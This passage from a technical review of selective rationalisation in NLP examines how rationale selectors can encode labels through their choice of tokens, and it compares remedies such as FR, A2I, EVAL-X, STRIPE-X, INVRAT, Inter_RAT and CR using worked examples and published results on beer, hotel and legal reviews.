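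Folded rationalisation (FR) makes the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors. Each needs only a small output layer of its own. The encoder processes full reviews for the selector, so the predictor benefits from text outside the rationale.

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that FR prevents codes. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Suppose that training has reached the optimum and someone inserts a dash into a review:

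1. The prediction should stay the same, because the dash is uninformative.
2. The selector should therefore pick the same tokens as before.
3. The encoder should therefore give the other tokens the same vectors as before.
4. A recurrent encoder processes a text token by token and updates a state vector as it goes. For the later vectors to stay the same, its state must be the same before and after the dash, so it in effect skips the dash.
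5. The predictor uses the same encoder. A rationale with only a dash and a rationale with only a comma therefore look identical to it, and the code stops working.

Steps 2 and 3 do not follow, because different selections can lead to the same prediction and different vectors can lead to the same selection. A working dash code, with an encoder that does not skip dashes, could be an optimum of the shared loss. A shared encoder probably makes codes harder to learn, but the argument does not rule them out. FR's decline from 63.4 to 51.0 in the planted-code test suggests that codes remain a problem.

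### Attacking the predictor to expose a code

Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that codes can arise even in a clean dataset, because the predictor learns only from what the selector picks. Suppose that dashes are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector happens to pick 55 from negative reviews for every 45 from positive ones. The predictor can lower its loss slightly by treating a dash as a sign of a negative review. This rewards the selector for picking dashes from negative reviews, so the imbalance grows.

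Liu and colleagues' experiment on the smell task is less convincing than this argument. They trained a selector only on the penalties for length and continuity, so its choice of 10% of the text had nothing to do with the label. A predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, which they take as evidence that the selections contained little sentiment.

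But the 95% did not carry over to held-out reviews, because the predictor had mostly memorised accidental patterns. A real code would also work on new reviews, since the same selector applies it there. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in the selections, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on such fragments. The experiment mainly shows how easily a predictor fits noise, which could be how a code begins.

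Their test for codes is more useful. It adds a third network, the attacker, which picks tokens from a review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a dash as negative, the attacker can pick a dash from a positive review. But if the predictor relies on actual remarks about smell, the attacker needs an unfavourable one, which most positive reviews don't have.

The remedy, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), alternates between two steps. One trains the attacker against the current predictor. The other trains the selector and predictor as in RNP, but also trains the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's selection.

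This might seem to punish real evidence too, because some positive reviews do contain unfavourable smell remarks. Liu and colleagues calculate how far the damage can go. Let p be the share of negative reviews from which the selector picks a certain sign of a negative label, and r the share of positive reviews from which the attacker picks the same sign. With equally many reviews of each kind, the predictor's best response to the sign is to predict "negative" with probability

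1 − r / (2(p + r)).

This is at least 75% as long as the sign is at least as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. It is 95% for an unfavourable smell remark with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1.

The formula also applies to a code such as a dash. If a dash is available in every review, p and r are both 1, and the probability is 75%. The predictor still responds to dashes, but the code now gives a loss of 0.42 bits per review, compared with 0.07 bits for the smell remark. The selector can therefore lower the loss by switching to the smell remark.

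In the beer experiments, the attacker usually succeeded against ordinary RNP, but only about half the time after A2I training, which is close to chance. An attack can also succeed without a code. For example, if a predictor confuses taste with smell, an unfavourable taste remark can mislead it in a review with a positive smell label. Liu and colleagues welcome this, because A2I then also teaches the predictor to ignore the wrong aspect, but the gains therefore cannot all be credited to the removal of codes.

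Adding A2I to RNP raised rationale F1 in all twelve comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, by 0.9 to 13.6 points. Adding it to FR also raised F1 every time, by 0.2 to 6.9 points. Each text result comes from a single run, so any one small gain is weak evidence, but the consistency of the gains is reasonable evidence that the method helps. On one artificial graph dataset, where Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5.

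The service aspect of the hotel reviews allows a comparison with the earlier remedies, at similar rationale lengths:

| Method | Accuracy | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.5 | 33.5 |
| A2R | 96.5 | 37.2 |
| DMR | not reported | 43.3 |
| FR | 94.5 | 44.8 |
| RNP with A2I | 97.0 | 47.1 |
| FR with A2I | 97.0 | 47.7 |

RNP again combines the highest accuracy with the worst rationales.

### Random masks as a test

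Researchers who study feature selection in general call this problem encoding. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated it with L2X, the system from *Learning to Explain*, on images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one of the 784 pixels, it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

EVAL-X tests whether the selected pixels were real evidence. It is a separate network trained on images in which each pixel is hidden with a probability of 50%. Because these masks are random, the network can learn only from the pixels' values, not from which pixels are shown. It classified 11.4% of images correctly from the pixels L2X selected, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

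REAL-X, from the same paper, uses this idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, so it cannot adapt to a code, and its selector learns to pick features that help this predictor. REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy on the digits, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This success may not carry over to text, since in Liu and colleagues' experiment on cross-entropy, a predictor trained on random selections from beer reviews learned nothing useful.

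### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem formally. A rationale gives the predictor two kinds of information: what the selected tokens are, and the fact that the selector picked exactly those positions. Let v be a set of positions and a the tokens found there. A selector encodes if, for some rationales that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on whether M = v once the tokens are known. For those rationales,

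P(Y | X_v = a, M = v) ≠ P(Y | X_v = a).

In the punctuation example, a review that contains a dash has a 50% probability of being labeled positive. If the selector picked the dash, the probability is 1.2%. A selector that always picks the same positions cannot encode the label, because its choice never varies.

The definition also covers rationales that look sensible. In the film review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector could detect from "not great" that the verdict is negative, but then pick "terrible". That word is usually a stronger sign of a bad review, but here it describes the reviewer's day.

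Puli and colleagues take a medical example from Jethani and colleagues. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts death. A selector that picks the better image but leaves out the blood test hides part of the evidence, and its choice of image reveals the test result.

EVAL-X can prefer this kind of encoding to an honest rationale. Suppose that the blood test is abnormal in half of all patients, that each image is equally likely to look good or bad, and that the relevant image predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. The other image is irrelevant. Someone who sees only the heart scan, without knowing whether it is the relevant image, can trust it with probability

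0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

EVAL-X makes its forecasts with this 70%. If the selector always picks the relevant image, the image is right 90% of the time, and the average log-probability of the true outcome is

0.9 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.64 bits.

A selector that always picks the heart scan does not encode, but it scores only −0.88 bits. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding selector can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score. But reaching that score here requires both the blood test and an image, so the proof does not help when the rationale can include only one feature.

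Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the average conditional mutual information between the label and the event M = v, given the selected tokens, multiplied by a weight, which they set to 20 in their experiments. In the medical example this information is 0.15 bits, so the encoding selector's score falls to about −3.6 bits. A selector that does not encode cannot score below −H(Y), here −1 bit, so any lower score means the selector encodes.

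They also tested the scores on images made of four patches, two with a colour and two with a cat or a dog. The colour determines which animal sets the label. The scores use natural logarithms, which puts the threshold at −0.69:

| Selected patches | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
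| Relevant animal only | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch that best supports the likely label on its own | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal in every image and left out the colour. Training on random masks therefore prevents arbitrary codes such as the dash, but not every kind of encoding.

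Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show another way to pass the EVAL-X test in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They let a classifier label a film review and then selected the ten words from the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. They consider this a failure because the selection depends on the predicted label and not on how the classifier reached it. The selection is worthless as an account of the classifier, but it is less clearly wrong as an account of the data, since words typical of negative reviews are real evidence of a negative label. It is deceptive because it leaves out words that support the opposite label, which can count as encoding under the definition by Puli and colleagues.

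STRIPE-X is designed to catch such cases, but it requires estimating how likely the selector is to pick exactly the mask v, given the tokens at the positions v selects. This is feasible with four patches. Puli and colleagues computed the score for explanations that the language model Llama 3 gave for short, formulaic film reviews, but only on the five most common selections. The estimate is much harder for beer reviews of around 145 words, because the same mask will rarely occur twice.

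## Penalties that steer selection away from spurious features

A selector can pick the wrong sentence even if it hides no code in its mask. When the smell remark, the overall verdict and the palate remark each predict the smell label in 90% of reviews, MMI gives all three the same score. Three methods keep MMI but add a component intended to favour causes. INVRAT (invariant rationalisation) compares groups of reviews, Inter_RAT (interventional rationalisation) is meant to correct for a confounder, and CR (causal rationalisation) checks how much each selected token contributes to the prediction.

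### The same remark in two groups of reviews

Chang and colleagues proposed INVRAT to break their own tie. It needs an extra variable E, the environment, which records the group a review belongs to. The groups could be beer brands, for example, since some brands smell better than others. Favourable smell remarks may then be more common in one group than in another, but a favourable remark should lead to a positive label with the same probability everywhere. INVRAT turns this into a condition:

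maximise I(Y; Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". For anyone who already knows the rationale, the group should give no further information about the label.

In the original example, half of the smell remarks are favourable. Chang and colleagues add a second environment in which 60% are favourable and nothing else changes. The share of positive labels rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The verdict still agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, but a favourable verdict is now stronger evidence, because positive labels are more common to begin with:

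P(positive | favourable verdict) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.926.

An unfavourable verdict becomes weaker evidence for the same reason. The palate remark shifts too:

| Selected remark | Favourable remark, positive label: first environment | Second environment | Unfavourable remark, negative label: first environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell (the cause) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
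| Verdict (an effect) | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Palate (neither) | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.883 |

Only the smell remark meets the condition. The information that distinguishes it from the other two comes entirely from the division into groups. If both groups had the same share of favourable smell remarks, and nothing else differed, all three remarks would meet the condition.

### Two predictors, one of which knows the group

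The condition has an equivalent form in terms of entropy:

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z).

Extra information cannot raise uncertainty on average, so the left side is never larger than the right. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | Z), and INVRAT estimates it with two predictors. One receives only the rationale, and the other also receives the environment. If Lᵢ and Lₑ are their lowest achievable losses, the selector minimises

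Lᵢ + λ · h(Lᵢ − Lₑ),

where λ is a weight and h is an increasing function, in the simplest case h(t) = t. The selector and the first predictor cooperate as in RNP. The second predictor works against them, since the penalty grows with the advantage it gains from the group. Only training requires the group, because the first predictor makes the final predictions.

The penalty in the example is tiny. If the two environments contribute the same number of reviews, knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty left by the verdict by 0.0017 bits and that left by the palate remark by 0.0004 bits. Chang and colleagues write that such a small difference in the share of favourable remarks is enough to show that the two remarks are spurious. This is true if the probabilities are known exactly, but distinguishing 0.0017 bits from chance would take several thousand reviews.

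Mixing the environments also breaks the tie, and the verdict now leaves about 0.0017 bits less uncertainty than the smell remark. With h(t) = t, the smell remark therefore has the lower loss only if the weight λ exceeds about 1.

INVRAT does not address label leakage through the mask. For example, the selector could pick a comma when the remark about smell is favourable and a dash when it is unfavourable. This code predicts the label equally well in both environments, so it incurs no penalty and gets the same score as selecting the remark itself.

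### The safest choice against the worst new reviews

Chang and colleagues also prove a result about reviews that differ from the training data. An opponent may change how common favourable smell remarks are, how the verdict depends on the remark and the label, and how the palate remark depends on the other two. Only the link from the smell remark to the label stays fixed. The theorem states that selecting the smell remark alone solves

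min over Z, max over the opponent's choices, of the test loss.

The proof works because the opponent can make the verdict and the palate remark unrelated to the label, and then no predictor that uses them can do better than one that uses only the smell remark. In the example, a predictor that relies on the smell remark has a loss of 0.47 bits whatever the opponent does. A predictor that has learned to assign 90% probability to the label the verdict indicates has a loss of 1.74 bits if the opponent makes the verdict random, and about 3 bits if the opponent makes it agree with the label only 10% of the time.

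The theorem identifies the safest rationale but does not prove that INVRAT finds it. It also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible predictor and training that reaches the global optimum. The smell remark alone is the best choice only in the worst case. If new reviews resemble the old ones, adding the verdict helps predict the label.

### Planted punctuation and correlated ratings

Chang and colleagues' first experiment used IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 for training. They randomly divided the training reviews into two environments and put a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each sentence. The mark matched the label with 90% probability in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it matched with 10% or 30% probability, so a classifier that relied on it would usually be wrong.

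RNP included the planted marks in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. INVRAT never included them and reached 87.1%. The mechanism works when the environments differ in the right way, but here the researchers designed the clue and the environments together and made the difference between environments large. Once the mark is known, knowing the environment reduces the remaining uncertainty by 0.047 bits, about 28 times the reduction for the verdict in the worked example.

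The beer experiment is closer to ordinary use because nobody planted anything. Chang and colleagues used linear regression to predict a review's rating for one aspect from its ratings for the others, leaving out the overall score. A small error means that the ratings move together. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors supplied the first environment, and the next quarter supplied the second. Each contained 5,000 reviews, half of them positive. With a fixed rationale length of 20 tokens, rationale F1 was as follows:

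| Aspect | RNP | RNP with a complement predictor | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Smell | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

With rationales of 10, 20 and 30 tokens, INVRAT had the highest F1 in eight of nine comparisons and fell 0.2 points short in the ninth. Accuracy would not have shown this advantage, since on the appearance aspect with 20 tokens the system with the complement predictor reached 82.6% and INVRAT 81.3%, even though INVRAT's rationales were far better. Crowd workers who saw only the selected words also guessed the aspect most reliably from INVRAT's selections.

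Chang and colleagues chose the training settings on reviews from the half with the largest errors, where aspects are less correlated. This helped all three systems, but it would not be possible with only strongly correlated reviews.

### Who draws the groups

The main objection is that useful environments are hard to construct. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that dividing a dataset usefully takes strong prior knowledge, such as extra labels for the spurious features. The beer experiment used such labels, since its groups came from ratings of the aspects that INVRAT was supposed to ignore. Liu and colleagues also object that a given division exposes only a limited set of spurious features, and they cite a theoretical result that finding a division that eliminates all of them is nearly impossible.

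Chang and colleagues offer a partial answer. INVRAT's users do not need to know which words are spurious, whereas earlier work on biased data mostly assumed that researchers knew the bias. Chang and colleagues also think suitable environments are easy enough to find, and suggest using beer brands. Brands would work well in the example where a good or bad brand influences both smell and taste. Knowing the brand reduces uncertainty about the smell label by another 0.12 bits after a taste remark, but by nothing after the smell remark. Grouping the same reviews by year would expose nothing if the mix of brands stayed constant. INVRAT's users therefore still need to group the data so that the spurious words predict the label better in some groups than in others.

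Another problem with the beer environments is that they depend on the label. INVRAT assumes that the environment has no direct link to the label, but Chang and colleagues grouped reviews by how far the target rating lay from its predicted value. In an extreme version of this, the reviews in the brand example would be split by whether the taste remark agrees with the smell label. The smell remark would then predict the label correctly in 97.6% of the group that agrees and only 66.4% of the other, so even the cause would fail the test. The taste remark would fail it more badly, with accuracies of 100% and 0%, which may be why the method still worked. The real division was milder, since both groups came from the half with the smallest errors.

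Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, had difficulty constructing environments for INVRAT when they used it as a baseline. Each review in their version of the beer data had a rating for only one aspect, so they first had to train models to fill in the missing ratings. INVRAT's F1 was 26.7 on appearance, 28.3 on smell and 23.8 on palate, against 20.0, 27.6 and 22.8 for RNP. Its earlier large advantage had mostly disappeared, though the encoder and the rationale format had changed too. They left INVRAT out of the hotel review comparison because they could not construct environments in the same way.

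### Correcting for the brand

If the confounder is known, a standard calculation removes its influence without any search for invariance. In the brand example, reviews with a favourable taste remark have a positive smell label 75.6% of the time. This happens only because 90% of those reviews are about good brands. Backdoor adjustment instead uses the share of good brands among all reviews, which is 50%. Since the smell label is positive for 82% of good-brand beers and 18% of bad-brand ones, the result is

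0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The taste remark no longer predicts anything. The same calculation for a favourable smell remark still gives 0.9, because the remark leads to a positive label equally often for both kinds of brand. In general,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, c) · P(c), summed over the values c of the confounder,

where do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of merely observing it. As *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) explains, this amounts to cutting the arrow from the confounder to X.

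According to *Some considerations on the back door theorem and conditional randomization* (2013), backdoor adjustment is valid only if the variables used for it block every backdoor path and none of them is an effect of X. The data must also include those variables. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) calls backdoor adjustment useless when the confounder is unavailable, and instead recommends a method that uses a variable lying between cause and effect.

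### Labels in place of the confounder

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies backdoor adjustment to both the selector and the predictor. The confounder is the "context prior", which influences the words in the text, the choice of rationale and the label. The paper's example is a criminal case in which a man punches another, who falls, hits his head and dies. The correct charge is manslaughter. But intentional homicide is more common and its case reports contain similar words about violence and death, so a classifier may predict it and ignore the words that indicate negligence.

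Nobody has recorded the context prior, so Inter_RAT uses the set of possible labels instead. Each label i has a vector cᵢ and a frequency P(cᵢ), which the researchers calculate before training. If eⱼ is the encoder's vector for token j, the selector computes the probability of selecting the token as

softmax( W₁eⱼ + W₂ Σ aᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ) ),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and aᵢ measures how similar the token is to label i. An exact adjustment would average the probabilities from separate softmax calculations. Inter_RAT moves the average inside a single softmax because this is cheaper. The predictor has a similar formula for the whole rationale.

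Yue and colleagues justify the substitution by treating the labels as partly observed effects of the hidden confounder. An effect of the confounder generally doesn't block the path through it, however. Smell labels in the brand example are an effect of the brand, but a positive label only makes a good brand more likely. The label is also an effect of the smell remark, so using it to adjust for the remark breaks the rule about effects. Taken literally, averaging over the true label would give

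Σ P(Y = positive | Z, Y = c) · P(c) = P(Y = positive),

which is the same for every rationale.

Inter_RAT avoids this absurd result because it uses the vectors of all labels for each token instead of the review's true label. But the added term then depends only on the token and on quantities that are the same for every review, so it contains no information about the brand, or any other confounder, beyond what is already in the text. It looks more like an extra layer that compares tokens with labels than a backdoor adjustment, though such a layer may still be useful for other reasons.

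### What Inter_RAT's results support

Yue and colleagues trained on the original, strongly correlated beer reviews. They also included DARE, a method without backdoor adjustment. At a sparsity level of 20%, rationale F1 was:

| Aspect | RNP | INVRAT | DARE | Inter_RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 42.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| Smell | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| Palate | 27.8 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 |

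Inter_RAT also had a higher F1 than DARE at sparsity levels of 10% and 30%, and its lead ranged from 1.1 to 5.4 points across the nine comparisons. On a separate set of film reviews, its F1 was 35.7, compared with 34.9 for A2R and 28.3 for INVRAT. The method evidently improves rationales, but we cannot tell from these scores whether it does so by removing confounding.

Two further experiments address that more directly, and the first concerns the predictor. When the sparsity level exceeds the length of the relevant passage, the selector has to add other words. If a reviewer writes that a beer "smells great and tastes terrific", a long enough rationale for smell will include the taste. Yue and colleagues compared the full method with a version that adjusts only the selector. On palate, the two predicted labels about equally well when rationales were short. As rationales grew longer, the full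 method kept improving, while the selector-only version improved slowly and sometimes got worse. The second adjustment therefore helps where they expected, though an extra layer in the predictor might help for the same reason.

The second experiment replaced the label frequencies with one half each. In the beer data, about 20 of every 21 appearance labels are positive. The change made the rationales worse, even for negative reviews, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the correct frequencies are critical for the adjustment. But the test set for appearance contains only 14 negative reviews. The benefit of correct label frequencies also doesn't show that labels can replace the confounder, whose frequencies the formula for backdoor adjustment uses.

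A comparison on Chinese court cases supports the simpler explanation. Inter_RAT predicted the charge with an F1 of 85.9, compared with 79.0 for RNP and 80.2 for INVRAT. NeurJudge, a legal-text system that doesn't select rationales, reached 87.0. Yue and colleagues point out that NeurJudge also compares the text with label vectors, and that its formula differs from Inter_RAT's mainly in omitting label frequencies. They interpret NeurJudge as an approximate causal intervention. It seems at least as reasonable to interpret Inter_RAT as a classifier with label vectors, although NeurJudge also benefits from features designed for legal texts.

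Three annotators trained in law and computer science rated the rationales for 100 of these cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Inter_RAT averaged 4.29, DARE 4.22 and INVRAT 3.57. Inter_RAT's lead over DARE is small, so the causal adjustment can again account for only a small improvement.

### Necessary and sufficient tokens

Zhang and colleagues' method, CR, needs neither environments nor a confounder. It starts from a simple account of labelling, in which a person reads the text, marks the important words and then decides on the label from the marked words alone. The choice of words is therefore a cause of the label, and it makes sense to ask what the label would have been with a different choice. Write Y(m) for the label that would result from setting the mask to m. For a text x with label y, two probabilities describe how the selection and the label are related:

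- The probability of sufficiency is P( Y(m) = y | M ≠ m, Y ≠ y, X = x ). Among cases with another selection and another label, it is the chance that selecting m would have produced y.
- The probability of necessity is P( Y(M ≠ m) ≠ y | M = m, Y = y, X = x ). Among cases with selection m and label y, it is the chance that another selection would have produced a different label.

A third probability combines them. It is the chance that selecting m produces y and not selecting m does not. Calculating it for a whole rationale is impractical, since a rationale of ten tokens has 1,023 alternatives in which at least one of them is missing. CR therefore examines one token at a time and keeps the rest of the selection fixed. The score for token j, called CPNS (conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency), is

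CPNSⱼ = P( Y(with j) = y and Y(without j) ≠ y | X = x ).

Nobody can observe both labels for the same text, so estimating this score requires assumptions. Zhang and colleagues use three:

- Consistency means that if the actual selection is m, the actual label is the one that setting the selection to m would have produced.
- Ignorability means that, once the text is known, the actual selection is independent of the labels that different selections would produce. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the text contains all the relevant information.
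- Monotonicity means that there are no cases in which the label would be y without the token but not with it.

Under all three, the score is a difference between two ordinary probabilities:

CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y | with j) − P(Y = y | without j).

Suppose that label y has a probability of 0.9 with the token and 0.6 without it. Then in at least 30% of cases, the label is y with the token but would not be y without it. Under monotonicity, the share is exactly 30%. Without monotonicity, it could be as high as 40%, with the token having the opposite effect in some other cases. Monotonicity is often doubtful during training. For example, a selector may pick "terrible" from a positive review in which the word describes the reviewer's day. CR therefore uses only the lower bound, which is the difference between the two probabilities if it is positive and zero otherwise.

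The predictor computes both probabilities by processing the rationale once as selected and once more for each token that CR removes. The training loss adds −μ times the average of log(CPNSⱼ + 1) to the usual prediction loss and sparsity term, where μ is the penalty weight.

Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the size of this constant also influences the optimisation, although Zhang and colleagues state that it does not. They define the score of a whole rationale as the geometric mean of its token scores, which is zero if any token is unnecessary. With the added 1, an unnecessary token contributes nothing, and a few useful tokens can make up for many useless ones.

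### Which spurious features CR can detect

CR gives the right answer in the brand example. When the rationale contains a favourable smell remark and a favourable taste remark, the label is positive with probability 0.9. Removing the taste remark leaves that probability unchanged, while removing the smell remark lowers it to 0.756. The taste remark therefore has a score of 0 and the smell remark a score of 0.144.

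CR doesn't break the tie in Chang and colleagues' example. The smell remark and the verdict together predict a positive label with probability 0.988, and removing either one lowers this to 0.9, so both score 0.088. They also score equally when each is selected alone. The tie remains because CR calculates its scores only from that example's probabilities, which don't distinguish the two remarks.

CR changes the selection but leaves the text as it is. Removing a remark about smell from the predictor's input tests what the predictor gains from the remark, but it doesn't test whether the reviewer would have given a different score if the beer had smelled different. Drawing that conclusion requires assuming that the mask under test reflects the labeller's own choice of words, but CR's mask comes from the selector.

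Zhang and colleagues' simulation does not test this harder case either. They draw two correlated features, X₁ and X₂, and add a third, X₃, which is X₁ plus noise. The label is positive when 1 + 0.5X₁ + X₂ is at least zero, so it depends only on X₁ and X₂. They generate a training set, a similar test set and a test set with a different correlation between X₁ and X₂, each with 2,000 examples. They then fit a logistic regression to each possible selection of features. In the similar test set, X₁ and X₂ together predict the label as accurately as all three features but have the highest CPNS. In the changed test set, they have both the highest accuracy and the highest CPNS.

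The true pair is as accurate as all three features, so the score only has to favour the smaller of two equally accurate selections. A penalty on length would do the same. The simulation includes no spurious feature that could replace a cause without reducing accuracy.

### Punctuation, patients and the price of removing tokens

In a more demanding test, Zhang and colleagues added a comma or full stop to the first sentence of the training and validation beer reviews but left the test reviews unaltered. The added mark matched the label with 80% probability. VIB, a baseline, has the same sparsity term as CR but no causal penalty, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect.

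| Method | Smell: added marks selected | Smell: rationale F1 | Palate: added marks selected | Palate: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 18.4 | 55.7% | 18.6 |
| VIB | 97.6% | 20.1 | 23.2% | 21.6 |
| FR | 41.2% | 27.0 | 11.6% | 21.7 |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 27.9 | 7.2% | 22.5 |
| CR | 37.9% | 37.8 | 3.0% | 23.8 |

The drop from VIB to CR is good evidence that the penalty discourages the planted clue. The comparison with FR is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues later found that they had trained FR with an unsuitable learning rate. With other settings, its F1 rose to between 39.0 and 42.7 on smell and between 29.3 and 34.7 on palate, higher than CR's in every case. On smell, accuracy fell considerably. On palate, just halving FR's training time gave an F1 of 32.6 and an accuracy of 76.3%, both better than CR's. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many added marks the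 retrained versions of FR selected.

A high CPNS is not reliable evidence that a rationale is free of spurious features. On the unaltered reviews, FR had the lowest CPNS of all the methods, although it selected fewer of the marks than RNP and VIB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FR selects tokens cautiously and so misses some necessary ones.

They also applied CR to the insurance records of 40,000 patients, with about 122 medical codes each. The patients had either geographic atrophy, a disease of the retina, or risk factors for it. The four methods tested predicted the disease almost equally well. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 84.3% for CR, 84.2% for FR, 84.0% for VIB and 83.3% for RNP.

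No expert had marked the relevant codes, so the evidence about rationales consists of examples. For one patient, CR selected codes for a visual field defect, an irregular heartbeat and diabetes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strong risk factors. VIB selected codes for the same three conditions, but also several irrelevant codes. The example suggests that CR's selections may be more focused, but it provides no evidence that the selected conditions cause the disease.

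Removing tokens one by one takes a lot of computation, so CR tests only a random sample of the selected tokens, equal to 5% of the text's length. A 90-token review then requires about four or five additional predictions in every training step. Zhang and colleagues also left out beer reviews of more than 120 tokens and acknowledge that the method does not scale well to long texts. Liu and colleagues call it feasible only for very short ones. This seems too strong, since Zhang and colleagues also ran CR on hotel reviews averaging 709 tokens, although the benefit there was small (an F1 of 36.9, against 35.3 for VIB).

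### How heavy the penalty should be

Besides objecting to the individual methods, Liu and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that adding a penalty to MMI is the wrong approach altogether. They write the combined loss as

L(Z) = L_MMI(Z) + λ · L_penalty(Z)

and compare its value for a causal feature, a spurious feature and noise. The MMI loss is usually lowest for the causal feature and highest for noise. The penalty is highest for the spurious feature. If λ is too small, the spurious feature still has a lower loss than noise, and a selector that starts out on noise may move to the spurious feature. If λ is too large, noise has a lower loss than the spurious feature, so a selector on the spurious feature may move to noise. The penalty may also drown out the difference between noise and the cause. Only at one weight in between are noise and the spurious feature equally bad, so that every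 improvement leads to the cause.

Liu and colleagues call this a qualitative analysis, and they do not measure what happens as the weight changes. INVRAT's film review experiment allows a rough calculation. Both environments had equally many positive and negative reviews, so noise has a loss of 1 bit and no penalty. The planted mark leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and has a penalty of 0.047 bits. The two losses are equal at

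0.72 + 0.047λ = 1, or λ ≈ 6.

Words that allow 87% accuracy leave about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the label, and they incur no penalty if they are causal. Their loss is then lower than that of both the mark and noise at every weight. If the assumptions hold, a poorly chosen weight can temporarily lead the selector to a wrong feature, but it cannot make a single wrong feature the best solution. The problem is therefore narrower than the argument suggests, though such detours can be serious, as RNP's failures after a head start on first sentences showed.

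A badly chosen penalty weight can do more harm when the assumptions fail. In Chang and colleagues' tie, with the two environments mixed, the verdict has a lower loss than the smell remark at any weight below about 1. Too large a weight does harm if the cause is also penalized, as in the brand example when the groups depend on whether the taste remark agrees with the smell label. The smell remark, which is the cause, then has a penalty of 0.12 bits, while noise has none, because both groups are half positive. Above a weight of about 4.4, noise has a lower loss than the smell remark.

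The assumption that noise has a smaller penalty than a spurious feature can also fail. In the tie example, 50% of labels are positive in one environment and 58% in the other. Knowing the environment therefore reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.0047 bits for someone who has seen only noise, but by 0.0017 bits for someone who has seen the verdict. No positive penalty weight can make noise and the verdict equally bad, because raising the weight increases the gap between them. INVRAT's experiments avoided this problem by balancing the labels within each environment.

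Zhang and colleagues trained CR on the beer reviews with penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Accuracy and F1 were stable from 0.01 to 1 but not at 10. Too large a weight can therefore do harm, but a hundredfold workable range does not suggest that the weight needs careful tuning.

Liu and colleagues' criterion scores higher than Inter_RAT, and they present this as confirmation of their argument about penalties. The comparison cannot confirm that argument, because Inter_RAT builds its adjustment into the selector and the predictor and has no penalty weight to set.

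## Minimum conditional dependence and d-separation

Liu and colleagues' own criterion avoids the question of how heavy a penalty should be, because it has no penalty for spurious features. Minimum conditional dependence (MCD) measures how much the remaining text X_-Z would still help someone predict the label after they have read the rationale Z. Ideally it would not help at all:

Y ⊥ X_-Z | Z.

The minimum conditional dependence criterion replaces the environment in INVRAT's condition with the remaining text, so nobody has to divide the reviews into groups. Liu and colleagues (2023) use d-separation, a rule for determining independence from a causal graph, to argue that a rationale meets the new condition exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label.

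### Open and blocked paths

DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, explains d-separation in terms of paths. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path connects them. Whether a path is open depends on how its arrows meet and on which variables are known.

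The graph of the brand example, T ← U → S → Y, contains a chain and a fork. The chain is U → S → Y, from the brand through the smell remark to the smell label. The brand alone predicts the label fairly well, since the label is positive for 82% of good-brand beers and 18% of bad-brand ones. But a favourable smell remark leads to a positive label 90% of the time for either kind of brand, so knowing the smell remark blocks the chain.

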